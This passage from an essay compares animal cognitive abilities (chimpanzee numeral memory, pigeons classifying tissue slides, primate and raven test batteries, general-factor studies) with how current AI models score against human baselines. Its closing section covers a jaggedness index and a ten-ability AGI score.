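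An anecdote from Matsuzawa counts against the after-image explanation. A noise outside once distracted Ayumu in the middle of a five-numeral trial. He turned back to the screen after ten seconds and still touched the squares in the right order. Roberts and Quillinan cite research in which people retained the location of a flashed symbol for only 150 to 300 milliseconds. A single trial is weak evidence, but the test would be easy to repeat with a deliberate delay.

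For a capability profile, how many tasks an ability helps with matters more than what the ability is called. Chimpanzees don't seem to have better memories than humans in general. In *A Species Difference in Visuospatial Working Memory*, Washburn, Gulledge and colleagues used a computer version of Concentration, the game of finding matching pairs among hidden pictures. Apes and monkeys did worse than human adults, whose scores fell when they couldn't use language. The chimpanzee Ayumu's strength therefore looks more like a talent for taking in a scene at a glance than a superior memory.

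### Chimpanzees in a competitive game

Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014), in *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, tested a different skill, choosing well against an opponent who is trying to do the same. Their chimpanzees played three simple competitive games. In such games, two players each pick left or right. The matcher wins if the picks agree and the mismatcher wins if they differ, so being predictable puts either player at a disadvantage.

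Game theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Suppose the matcher gets three pieces of apple if both pick left and one piece if both pick right, while the mismatcher gets two pieces whenever the picks differ. If the mismatcher picks left with probability q, the matcher can expect 3q pieces from picking left and 1 − q from picking right. At equilibrium these must be equal, or the matcher would always pick the better side:

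3q = 1 − q, so q = 1/4.

The mismatcher should therefore pick left only a quarter of the time, even though its own prize is the same on both sides. By the same reasoning, the matcher should pick each side half the time, even though its prize is three times as large on the left.

Martin and colleagues found that the chimpanzees' choices were extremely close to the equilibrium rates and shifted as predicted when the payoffs changed. Two groups of people were further from equilibrium and responded less to changes in the payoffs and to earlier rounds. Like the chimpanzees, these people did not know their opponents' payoffs at first and could not talk to each other.

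It is less clear that the chimpanzees were better at the game. Playing at equilibrium protects a player from exploitation, but it doesn't exploit an opponent's mistakes. If every win earns the same reward, a player who picks sides at random wins half the rounds against any opponent, even one who always picks left. A player who noticed that the opponent always picks left could win every round. People who stray from equilibrium may be trying to outguess each other, which is a poor strategy in this game but useful in many others. Players can also move towards equilibrium by repeating whatever was recently rewarded, without thinking about the opponent. The result is good evidence that chimpanzees adjust quickly to rewards, but weak evidence that they are better strategists than people.

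### Seed stores, tissue slides and three lit keys

Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn in several thousand places and lives on them for months. Balda and Kamil (1992), in *Long-term spatial memory in Clark's nutcracker*, let captive birds bury seeds and tested their memory of the locations between 11 and 285 days later. Even after the longest interval, the birds found their seeds more often than expected by chance. In an earlier experiment, Kamil and Balda controlled which holes were open for burying, so that the birds couldn't succeed just by searching the kinds of spot they preferred.

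Balda and Kamil tested only birds, so there is no human baseline. Few people could probably remember thousands of hiding places for months, and anyone who had to keep track of that many would probably use a map instead. The nutcracker's advantage also seems quite specific. Olson, Kamil and colleagues (1995) compared nutcrackers with three other seed-storing species from the crow family and found that nutcrackers were best at remembering locations but had no such lead at remembering colours.

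Pigeons can learn to tell benign from malignant breast tissue, a task evolution can't have prepared them for. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues showed pigeons magnified images of tissue samples and gave them food for classifying them correctly. The birds' accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to about 85% in roughly two weeks. They did nearly as well on images they had never seen, so they hadn't just memorized the training images. When the researchers pooled the responses of four birds, accuracy reached 99%.

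The pigeons also learned to spot tiny calcium deposits in mammograms, which can indicate cancer. They couldn't learn to judge suspicious masses, which radiologists also find hard, and memorised the training images without being able to classify new ones. This unevenness suggests that the birds are good at recognising textures and fine detail, which is part of a pathologist's job. Pathologists also have to decide where on a slide to look, recognise unexpected diseases and explain the findings to a surgeon.

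Herbranson and Schroeder (2010), in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, gave six pigeons a version of the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another that he knows is empty, and the contestant may then stay or switch. The first pick is right one time in three, so staying wins a third of the time and switching wins two thirds. Most people think the odds are even and stay.

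For the pigeons, lit keys replaced the doors and grain was the prize. They switched on 36% of trials on the first day and 96% on the thirtieth. Students who played 200 rounds of a similar game were still switching only about two thirds of the time at the end. A player who switches with probability s wins with probability

(2/3)s + (1/3)(1 − s) = (1 + s)/3.

This gives the pigeons about 65% and the students about 56%. The difference is real but modest, and the students had much less time to notice it. A person who has understood the argument will switch every time from the first round and can apply the same reasoning when there are a hundred doors. The pigeons needed only to learn which behaviour brought more grain. They learned a better policy than the students did, but the experiment is not evidence that they are better at probability.

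### What else could explain a win

Unequal practice is a problem in other chimpanzee experiments too. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023) taught the six Kyoto chimpanzees to order numerals up to 19. The training took three years and eight months, with each mother and child taking part on 477 to 630 days. The researchers then compared how quickly the chimpanzees and six people with no training in the task touched visible numerals in ascending order. With four numerals, the chimpanzees took about 700 milliseconds on average to make the first touch, and the people took about 1,000. They acknowledge that years of daily use may have made the chimpanzees faster with the device.

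The two species may also have had different goals. A chimpanzee got a bit of raisin or apple for a correct answer and three seconds of blank screen for a wrong one, so it lost little by guessing quickly. People seem to have cared more about avoiding mistakes. One person took around five or six seconds per trial and made no mistakes, and the researchers left that person's times out of the average. When a trial looked hard, the chimpanzee Ai sometimes made an easy mistake on purpose to get to the next trial, so her score understates what she could do.

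Verbal instructions usually give people an advantage, because they can learn the rule from one sentence, while chimpanzees have to work it out from chimes, buzzers and food. But instructions may also lead people to treat the task as a test of accuracy. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa propose testing people without verbal instructions, which would show whether they still put accuracy first.

An apparent advantage in memory or reasoning is sometimes partly sensory. Roberts and Quillinan cite findings that chimpanzees' eyes make more and shorter stops per second than people's do. A chimpanzee may therefore see more of a briefly visible screen and have more to remember. In the online game, the distance between successive numerals predicted people's scores better than viewing time did, which suggests that people were trying to look at each numeral in turn. Similarly, a dog's advantage over its handler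 in finding hidden drugs comes from its sense of smell, not from better searching.

Another error is to compare an outstanding animal with average people. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees opened boxes for food and had to avoid reopening empty ones. The best could remember at least four items, and one could remember more than seven. In the hardest version, where the chimpanzees could rely only on the boxes' appearance, one named Kofi opened an average of 5.67 boxes before making a mistake, compared with 4.0 for seven-year-old children in an earlier study. Read and colleagues object that the children's figure averages all participants, whereas Kofi was the only chimpanzee to reach the six-box level in that version. The other eight averaged about 3.4, even after an adjustment that probably favours them.

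Errors can also hide an animal's ability. De Waal's capuchin monkeys kept doing badly at face recognition on one particular day of the week. His team eventually worked out that a fidgety student volunteer was making the monkeys nervous.

### From animals to AI

Even allowing for these objections, the pigeon and nutcracker examples show that a skill can reach or exceed the human level without the rest of the human profile. A mind does not have to acquire language, planning or social understanding before it can sort cancer slides accurately. This is a modest result, since a pocket calculator also exceeds humans at arithmetic and can do little else. The animal examples show that such uneven profiles also occur in creatures that perceive, learn and act for themselves, and that they can include skills that take people years of professional training.

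These results are compatible with the view that advanced AI will have a human-like profile, because that view is about systems that can do most of what people can do, and the animals in these experiments can't. Matsuzawa's *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009) reports that the young Kyoto chimpanzees did well with numerals but less well at imitation and at matching information from different senses, among other tasks. Their abilities are mostly below the human baseline, with perhaps one above it. Such isolated strengths could disappear as a mind becomes more general.

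People also look narrow when tested on animals' tasks. The psychologist David Premack, whom de Waal quotes, held that humans have all cognitive abilities and can apply them to anything, whereas each animal has a few that serve a single goal. But people chose which abilities to list. A list based on what nutcrackers do would include finding last autumn's seeds under snow, and humans would score badly on it. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general at all for much the same reason, and the argument also fits the idea of AI as a strange intelligence.

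The reply is right that "narrow" means little without a list of tasks, and Premack's contrast is too sharp. Chimpanzees learned to use Arabic numerals and pigeons learned to use tissue slides, though neither played any part in their evolution. But it doesn't follow that people and pigeons are equally narrow. With practice, people caught up with Ayumu on five numerals, and a person with a poor memory can use a map. People can also take on tasks that other species do, and even train pigeons to help with human tasks, while no pigeon has done anything comparable. If generality means how many unfamiliar tasks a mind can learn or find a way around, humans are far ahead on almost any list not drawn up to favour a particular animal.

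That leaves humans as the only clear example of a generally capable mind in these comparisons, and one example isn't enough to tell whether other profiles are possible. Matsuzawa suggests that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had a memory like Ayumu's, and that our ancestors lost it as they acquired language. If he is right, our ancestors once had a better memory of this kind than people do now, but far less language, and they reached the human profile partly by losing that memory. AI developers would have little reason to copy that loss.

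The evidence for the theory is slight, because nobody can test the common ancestor and the chimpanzees' advantage in memory is disputed. Matsuzawa also proposed that the meanings people attach to numerals make it harder to remember the numerals' positions. Roberts and Quillinan tested this by replacing the numerals with colours, arrows and arbitrary symbols, which should have made the game easier if Matsuzawa was right. Players instead got 10% fewer symbols right per trial on average, although this may be because numerals are more familiar.

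## Whether animal abilities come separately or together

The pigeons that sort tissue slides show that an animal can have one skill without most of the others, but not that this is normal. If animals that do well at one task usually do well at the rest, such pigeons are exceptions, and we might expect an AI that plans well to remember and cooperate well too. To find out whether abilities come together in this way, researchers have to give the same animals a test battery, which is a set of many different tasks.

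### Chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-olds

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward while cups changed places. Six were about other minds, such as learning from a demonstration or working out what someone was trying to do.

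They wanted to test two explanations of human intelligence. One is that larger brains give humans greater general intelligence than apes, in which case the children should do better on both physical and social tasks. The other, the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, is that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another and gain most of their other advantages by using those skills as they grow up. In that case, children too young for school should do better only on the social tasks.

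The percentages of correct responses were as follows. The first three rows are physical skills and the last three are social.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Overall, the children and the chimpanzees both scored 68% on the physical tasks, and the orangutans scored 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. Lucky guesses were possible on most of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, so the apes' drop from physical to social tasks means little. Comparing species on the same tasks is more informative, because guessing can shrink a gap between two species but can't remove it. Guessing alone therefore doesn't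 explain why the chimpanzees and the children scored about the same on the physical tasks.

The choice of tasks partly explains this. Children were much better than chimpanzees at using a rattling sound to find food (85% against 61%), but 74% of the chimpanzees and only 23% of the children used a stick to get a reward that was out of reach. The stick task was a single trial, yet it made up a quarter of the causality score. Without it, the children lead on causality by 80% to 63%.

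The social gap also depends heavily on one task. The overall social score appears to be a plain average of the three social rows, so the social learning task, with only three trials, counts for a third of it. Without that task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20. That is still a wide gap, but much of the original lead came from copying a demonstration rather than from understanding others in general. Both ape species did as well as the children at pointing out which cup held a reward.

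Herrmann and colleagues suggest that humans might instead specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, because the children also led on the causality tasks that didn't involve handling a tool. The human advantage would then include some physical skills as well as social ones.

The study shows that two species can perform equally on one broad group of skills and very differently on another, which couldn't happen if intelligence were a single scale. It doesn't show that chimpanzees are at human level on physical tasks in any sense that a forecaster would use, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and were compared with two-year-old children.

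Monkeys also fit that scale poorly. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt and colleagues) reports that olive baboons and long-tailed macaques did about as well as the apes on most of the tasks. Chimpanzees have much larger brains than macaques but beat them only on spatial tasks and tool use. Either these skills don't depend much on brain size, or the battery is too coarse to detect the differences.

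### The same battery for ravens and parrots

*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) tested eight hand-raised ravens on an adapted version of the battery at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months. The ravens answered by pointing or pecking with their beaks. They did about equally well on physical and social tasks, and their scores hardly changed with age. They were best with quantities and worst with space.

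The ravens' scores were similar to the apes' on quantities and on reading someone's intentions, slightly lower on causality and communication, and clearly lower on space. On the three tasks where the score expected from guessing can't be calculated, including social learning, Pika and colleagues found no significant difference between ravens and apes. With only eight birds, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The evidence that the gap between ravens and apes varied from skill to skill was only borderline (p = 0.059). A raven that matched the apes at social learning would still be far below the children, who solved 86% of the trials while the apes solved no more than 10%.

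The weak spatial scores are surprising because ravens hide food in many places and steal from one another's stores, so they should be good at remembering locations. Pika and colleagues suggest that the birds may have seen the experimenter as a rival for the food. It's also possible that remembering a hiding place in a landscape and following a cup across a tray depend on largely different abilities.

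Parrots did much worse. *Primate cognition test battery in parrots* (Krasheninnikova, Berardi et al., 2019) tested four species, with 37 birds according to the review *Recent developments in parrot cognition*. The parrots performed at chance level throughout, although the same species had done well in earlier studies. Yet they did significantly worse than the primates on only one of the battery's scales.

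Both findings can be true because the primates were often not far above chance. In the raven version, a bird that guesses gets 50% both on following an experimenter's cues and on reading intentions. Chimpanzees scored only 63% and 59% on the corresponding tasks in 2007. A parrot that guessed would look nearly as socially skilled as a chimpanzee, so the social half of the battery is a poor measure of how non-human species differ.

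The parrots may also have had less opportunity to show what they could do. The two people who tested the ravens had raised them by hand. Pika and colleagues note that the parrots' testers were ten familiar experimenters, who had not raised them, and four unfamiliar assistants. The two studies can't show how much of the difference between ravens and parrots comes from the birds themselves and how much comes from their relationship with the testers.

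### Self-control in 36 species

*The Evolution of Self-Control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014) tested fewer skills in many more species, giving 567 animals from 36 species one or both of two tasks. In the A-not-B task, an animal found food under container A three times, then watched someone move the food from A to B and had to resist searching in A again. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The researchers then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal had to go round to the end again instead of bumping into the wall in front of the visible food.

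Across the 23 species that did both tasks, average scores correlated at 0.53. This is a fairly strong link for animal research, but a species' score on one task accounted for only about 28% of the variation in the other, even though both tasks were supposed to measure the same ability. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, accounting for up to 60% of the variation, depending on the measure. Brain volume relative to body size accounted for just 3% of the variation in the combined score. The Asian elephant was an exception to the pattern, with the largest brain in the sample but the lowest score on the A-not-B task.

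Later studies weakened the result further. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* reanalysed the A-not-B scores and found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance. The other groups were small, apparently including just three bird species, so this is better evidence that the task is hard than that birds lack self-control. *The comparative science of “self-control”* argues that the two tasks do not reveal how self-control evolved. They only require an animal to hold back a movement, while many researchers use "self-control" for something more demanding, such as turning down a small reward now to get a larger one later.

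Birds also complicate the link with brain size. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues reported in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* that these three members of the crow family matched great apes on the cylinder task, despite far smaller brains. Brain size still predicted scores when the team compared birds with other birds, as Chappell (2016) explains in *Bird brains*. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports good results for an even smaller songbird. Parrots again did badly, which prompted the paper *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* The same question applies to most comparisons in this field, because a failure can always come from the test rather than a lack of ability.

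### Do abilities rise together?

If abilities came together, scores on different tasks would be correlated, and a general factor would account for much of the variation. Researchers have looked for this pattern by comparing the averages of different species and by comparing individuals of the same species. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) review both kinds of comparison in *The evolution of general intelligence*.

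The species comparisons found strong links between abilities. Deaner and colleagues (2006) combined published results from nine kinds of laboratory task for 24 groups of primates, mostly genera. A single dimension correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings. Instead of test results, Reader and colleagues (2011) used reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hard-to-reach food in 62 primate species. A single factor accounted for 65% of the variation. If all five measures were equally correlated with one another, each correlation would have to be about 0.56 to produce that figure.

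Species that did well in Deaner and colleagues' laboratory data also tended to do well in Reader and colleagues' reports of clever behaviour. Reports alone could make well-studied species look clever at everything, because they depend on how closely people have watched each species. MacLean and colleagues corrected for how much researchers had studied each species and still found a similar link between the reports and their own self-control scores.

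The evidence from individuals is weaker. Herrmann and colleagues (2010) reanalysed results from 15 of the 16 tasks in their battery and found no single general factor in either the 106 chimpanzees or the 105 children. The chimpanzees' scores fell into two groups, one of them spatial, and the children's into three. Hopkins and colleagues (2014) then gave 13 of the tasks to 99 other chimpanzees and did find a general factor. Genetic differences accounted for about 53% of the variation in that factor, and the results held up when 86 of the animals repeated the tests two years later.

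The disagreement is partly about statistics. Herrmann and colleagues used a method that requires the researcher to say in advance which tasks belong together, while Hopkins and colleagues derived the groupings from the data. Even in the Hopkins data, the general factor seemed to disappear when the researchers *rotated* the factors, a standard step that re-expresses them so that each task belongs mostly to one. Burkart and colleagues consider rotation a poor choice when looking for a general factor, because it spreads any such factor across several others.

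Small samples are a bigger problem. Researchers have reported general factors in macaques, tamarins, dogs, robins and bowerbirds, but sometimes from fewer than 20 animals. If the true correlation between two tasks is 0.185, a study of 16 birds could easily measure anything from about −0.34 to 0.62. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that researchers explained the results of three earlier studies with a single factor even though many of the correlations between tasks were below 0.25.

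Poirier and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 such correlations and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). Scores on one task therefore account for only about 3% of the variation in scores on another. They conclude that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak.

This seems to contradict the many mouse studies in which a general factor explains 30% to 40% of the variation, about as much as in people. But with k tests that all correlate at r, the first principal component accounts for

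(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variance. With six tests and r = 0.185, this is 32%. The mouse results are therefore about what we should expect if the links between abilities are real but weak. The similarity to the human figure may also mislead, since a share of 40% requires an average correlation of 0.28 with six tests but 0.36 with fifteen.

Recent work has added species without changing this picture much. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (2024) reports another general factor, but warns that samples in this field tend to be too uniform, for example only male laboratory mice of one type or only the boldest wild birds. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs and says the factor remains a statistical construct until other evidence connects it with general intelligence.

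### Why species and individuals can disagree

Abilities can go together across species but hardly at all within them. Suppose three species average 20, 50 and 80 points on a memory test and the same on a reasoning test. Across species, the two averages are perfectly correlated. Within each species, the animals that remember best could still be no better than average at reasoning.

The reverse is also possible. Within each of two species, individuals with better memories might also reason better because they are healthier. But if one species has specialised in memory and the other in reasoning, the species with the better memory on average will be worse at reasoning.

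Burkart and colleagues give several reasons why real studies find stronger links between abilities across species than among individuals. Averaging over many animals removes most of the noise from one animal's bad day. In comparisons of individuals, if this noise makes up half the variation in scores on each of two tests, a true correlation of 0.6 shows up as 0.3. The species comparisons also ranged from lemurs to great apes, and a wider range of ability makes a general factor look stronger.

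Studies that mixed the two levels found less evidence of a general factor. In *A Modular Mind?*, Amici and colleagues (2012) analysed 17 tasks with 99 animals from seven primate species and found no such factor. But seven species may be too few to detect one, and four of them were great apes, which are probably close in general ability, so small differences in habits, such as how much a species likes to handle objects, could hide any overall pattern.

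Comparing species is arguably more relevant to AI than comparing individuals of one species, because species differ in how their minds are built and not only in how well those minds develop. Yet even a perfect correlation between abilities would leave open whether any one mind is well rounded, as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* also points out. Arden and Zietsch (2017) go further in a reply to Burkart and colleagues, and their main objection is the reply's title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

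### Four explanations

On one view, which the psychologist Sara Shettleworth has helped develop, an animal mind is largely a collection of separate adaptations. Natural selection can improve a bird's memory for hidden seeds without improving anything else, and an animal can lose one ability without disturbing the rest. Burkart and colleagues treat this as the null model, which evidence for general intelligence in animals has to rule out. Their example is a digging wasp, which measures a hole before putting a larva and its food inside. The wasp is following a fixed routine, though it looks like reasoning, and has to start the whole sequence again if something interrupts it partway.

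This view explains the nutcracker's memory and the weak correlations between individuals very well. It explains less well the strong links across primate species, and why ravens, which store food, do worst on spatial tasks. Its supporters also have to be careful about what counts as an adaptation. Someone who has practised algebra for years solves equations quickly and effortlessly, though nobody evolved to do it. Burkart and colleagues argue that animals, too, can learn a skill by general means until it looks built in. For example, chimpanzees from communities that use sticks as tools readily see a stick as a tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not.

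In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates, from fish to apes. One species might do better on a test than another because it was less afraid, hungrier, better at seeing the test objects or more used to people. He made an exception for humans because they have language.

The conflicting results for parrots are what Macphail would have expected. Researchers can check his explanation directly within a species. In a study of 43 mice, Matzel and colleagues (2006) measured 21 other traits and found that fear, general activity and physical or sensory ability did not explain the animals' general learning ability. Doing the same when comparing an elephant with a lemur is far harder. Macphail's position is useful as a warning, but almost any result is compatible with it, because two species always differ in some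 way that nobody has ruled out as the cause.

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi (2024) propose that humans differ from other animals mainly in how much information they can process, and that this one increase produced many different human abilities. Suppose one mind can keep three things in view at once and another can keep six. They do equally well on tasks that require three or fewer, but only the second can do tasks that require four, five or six, so it appears to have a set of special talents. A gap like the one between children and chimpanzees on social tasks could arise this way if those tasks require more information at once, though the battery wasn't designed to test that.

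Capacity is the explanation most favourable to the idea that AI must develop a human-like profile, because increasing it would improve many skills. But as with Yudkowsky's core ability, those skills need not reach human level at the same time. In the example, a mind whose capacity grew from three to six would master the four-item tasks first and the six-item tasks last. An AI with a large capacity but poor information about some part of the world would also have uneven skills.

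The evidence for capacity is mixed. MacLean and colleagues' finding about absolute brain volume supports it, as does their observation that human brains resemble other primate brains and are notable mainly for their size. The crow family is a difficulty for it, because a raven's brain weighs around 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Pika and colleagues cite a count in which songbird and parrot brains had twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same size, but even at that density a raven would have far fewer neurons than a chimpanzee. Capacity therefore can't simply mean volume or the total number of neurons.

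Finally, human success may owe less to individual ability than to culture. In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion, a commenter summarises the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument in *The Secret of Our Success* that people inherit far more than they could work out for themselves. Most people can learn mathematics, but few could have invented Arabic numerals. European explorers often died in places where local people lived comfortably, and small groups that became isolated sometimes lost the ability to make things such as boats.

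Culture and general ability can go together. Burkart and colleagues argue that learning from others uses mostly the same mental processes as learning alone, so selection for one tends to improve the other. They also discuss a model by van der Maas and colleagues, in which abilities start out independent and help one another as a child grows. For instance, good attention makes it easier to learn words, and knowing words makes it easier to remember things. In this model, test scores come to correlate without a common ability behind them.

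The children in Herrmann and colleagues' study fit the cultural account best, although the study tested children of only one age and only two kinds of ape. Across animals, Burkart and colleagues favour a mix of some general ability and many specialised skills, with the balance varying between species. This view best fits both the strong correlations across species and the weak ones among individuals. It means that strength in one area is some evidence of strength in another, but not nearly enough to predict a whole capability profile.

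### Crows and apes as a natural experiment

The ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 300 million years ago. A mammal's cortex has six layers, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain lacks that layered structure. Recent work cited by Pika and colleagues suggests that the two are organised more similarly than anatomists thought. Even with their long separation and different brains, great apes and members of the crow family share several flexible skills. Both can judge quantities, follow a person's gaze, hold back an unhelpful movement and give up a small reward for a larger one later.

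Crows and apes have arrived at similar skills with quite different brains, so an AI with an unfamiliar architecture could still have a familiar capability profile. This weakens one of the reasons Chilson and Schwitzgebel give for expecting AI minds to differ greatly from ours, which is that their architecture does. If flexible problem-solving requires self-control, memory and an understanding of causes, any system that becomes good at it may have to acquire all three.

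Crows and apes may also have similar skills because they face similar demands. Both live in complicated societies and eat many kinds of food, some of it hard to reach. Each demand could have favoured its own skill, so that the skills appeared together without depending on one another. MacLean and colleagues have some evidence that the demands have separate effects. Among primates, species that ate a wider range of foods showed more self-control, while species that lived in larger groups did not.

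The match also partly reflects the choice of tests. Researchers tested ravens with a battery designed for primates, so a raven's ability to store food, fly acrobatically or steal from a rival's cache barely affected the result. The two lineages also share only part of the human profile. Neither has developed language, or the kind of culture in which each generation builds on the discoveries of the last. The ravens reached their full scores by four months of age, so similar skills don't imply a similar course of development.

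The evidence from crows and apes therefore suggests that some flexible skills tend to occur together, but not that the rest of the human profile comes with them. Even the first conclusion is tentative because it rests on only two well-studied lineages. Parrots could have provided a third, but their results are inconsistent.

### What evolution pays for

This evidence can tell us only so much about AI, partly because energy limits which abilities animals evolve. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, which an animal has to get from food. Burkart and colleagues argue that general ability benefits an animal less reliably than a specialised skill and may also need more brain tissue. It will evolve only where its benefits outweigh the energy it uses. This may partly explain the link between varied diets and self-control, since MacLean and colleagues suggest that animals with broad diets may be the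 ones that get enough energy to support a large brain.

An animal species also needs a minimum level of every skill its survival depends on. A bird with a superb memory will probably leave no offspring if it never notices hawks. AI systems don't have to meet a comparable minimum to stay in use. A model that writes excellent proofs but can't tell whether a car will fit into a parking space can still be valuable enough that its developer keeps running it, so AI profiles could easily be more uneven than those of any animal.

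Developers could also use the same freedom to aim for a human-like profile. Training takes energy and money, but they can supply both on a scale no animal could. Unlike evolution, they can plan ahead, so they can train a skill that has no immediate use. We therefore can't predict from the correlations in animals which targets developers will choose.

Domestic dogs are probably the closest animal parallel, because living with people has shaped their evolution for thousands of years. Herrmann and colleagues cite findings that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Life among people seems to have favoured skill at dealing with people, and dogs gained that skill without matching chimpanzees on physical tasks.

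## How current AI systems score against human baselines

Researchers can compare a raven with a chimpanzee because both do the same tasks and receive a percentage score on each. AI test results come in different units, such as points out of 15 and ratings above 1,000, so a capability profile needs a common scale.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues use human scores to build that scale. For each task, they subtract the human average μ from the model's score x and divide by the standard deviation σ of the human scores:

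z = (x − μ) / σ.

They then cap the results at a limit C, for which they suggest 3. Anything above 3 becomes 3, and anything below −3 becomes −3. Without a cap, one task at which a model is thousands of times better than people would swamp all the others. A task that no human can do at all would have a standard deviation of zero, and the result would be infinite. Finally, they take the standard deviation of the N capped values z′ around their mean m:

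J = √( Σ(z′ − m)² / N ).

This is the jaggedness index. It is 0 for a perfectly smooth profile and can't exceed C.

The example uses two of Google's Gemini models and two tests. One test is the AIME, an American school mathematics contest on which people averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. The other is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles on grids, on which people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

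| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Mathematics, standardised | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning | 41% | 75% |
| Visual reasoning, standardised | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mean of the two | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2, or 0.91. The newer model is better at both tasks, and its profile is smoother because its visual reasoning improved more than its mathematics.

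Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the method, and two tasks can't establish a trend. If we add a third task on which both models score at the lower cap of −3, the index becomes 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The models now seem to be getting more jagged, because the gap between the capped score and the other two is wider for the newer model.

The tests also have ceilings. The AIME has 15 problems, so a perfect score is worth 2.50 standard deviations, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 is worth 1.57. Any model with perfect scores on both will have an index of about 0.47, however uneven its other abilities are. Gemini 3 Pro had almost no room left to improve in mathematics, which made it easy for its visual reasoning score to catch up.

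The choice of baseline also affects the indices. People who sit the AIME have already done well in an earlier contest, and Morris and colleagues describe them as experts, but the people who did the grid puzzles were not experts. If the mathematics baseline were the average adult, both Gemini models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would raise their indices to 2.01 and 1.26.

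Lowering the cap to 2 would make only a small difference, leaving the older model at 1.50 and bringing the newer one down to 0.76. But the cap becomes a serious problem for systems far beyond human level. A system that was 4, 10 and 40 standard deviations above people on three skills would get an index of 0. For such systems, the index would not help us determine whether AI is becoming more human-like or merely superhuman at everything. Morris and colleagues mention an alternative based on medians, which can cope with extreme values.

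Dividing by the human standard deviation has an odder effect, because the index then depends on how much people differ from one another as well as on how badly the model does. If adults average 95% on a test with a standard deviation of 2 points, a model that scores 85% is five standard deviations below them, even though it gets most of the questions right. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the same shortfall is only half a standard deviation. Giving more weight to the first shortfall is somewhat reasonable, since it is more surprising to fail at what nearly everyone can do.

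The index is still useful because it requires a human score for every test, which most published results lack. But its value depends on a sensible list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues discuss three ways to get one. A list of occupational skills can run to about 14,000 entries, and a list based on what people currently use AI for will soon be out of date. Psychologists' lists of mental abilities usually have only ten to twenty headings, and two large groups of researchers have tried to build AI tests on those.

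### Two batteries built on human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. It scores AI on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, chosen from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. This theory divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Psychologists derived it from more than a century of factor analysis of test results.

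| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score rose from 27% to 57% in about two years, but GPT-5 still scored zero on storing long-term memories. It also showed no improvement in speed or in retrieving what it knows, a category that includes not making things up.

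GPT-5's 57% is best understood as the share of the human profile it has filled in, not as slightly more than half of human intelligence. Points for each ability stop at 10, so a model far better than an educated adult at mathematics gets no credit for the difference. Only a score of 100% means human-level on every skill in the set. A system with 5.7 points for each ability would have the same total as GPT-5 but a much smoother profile.

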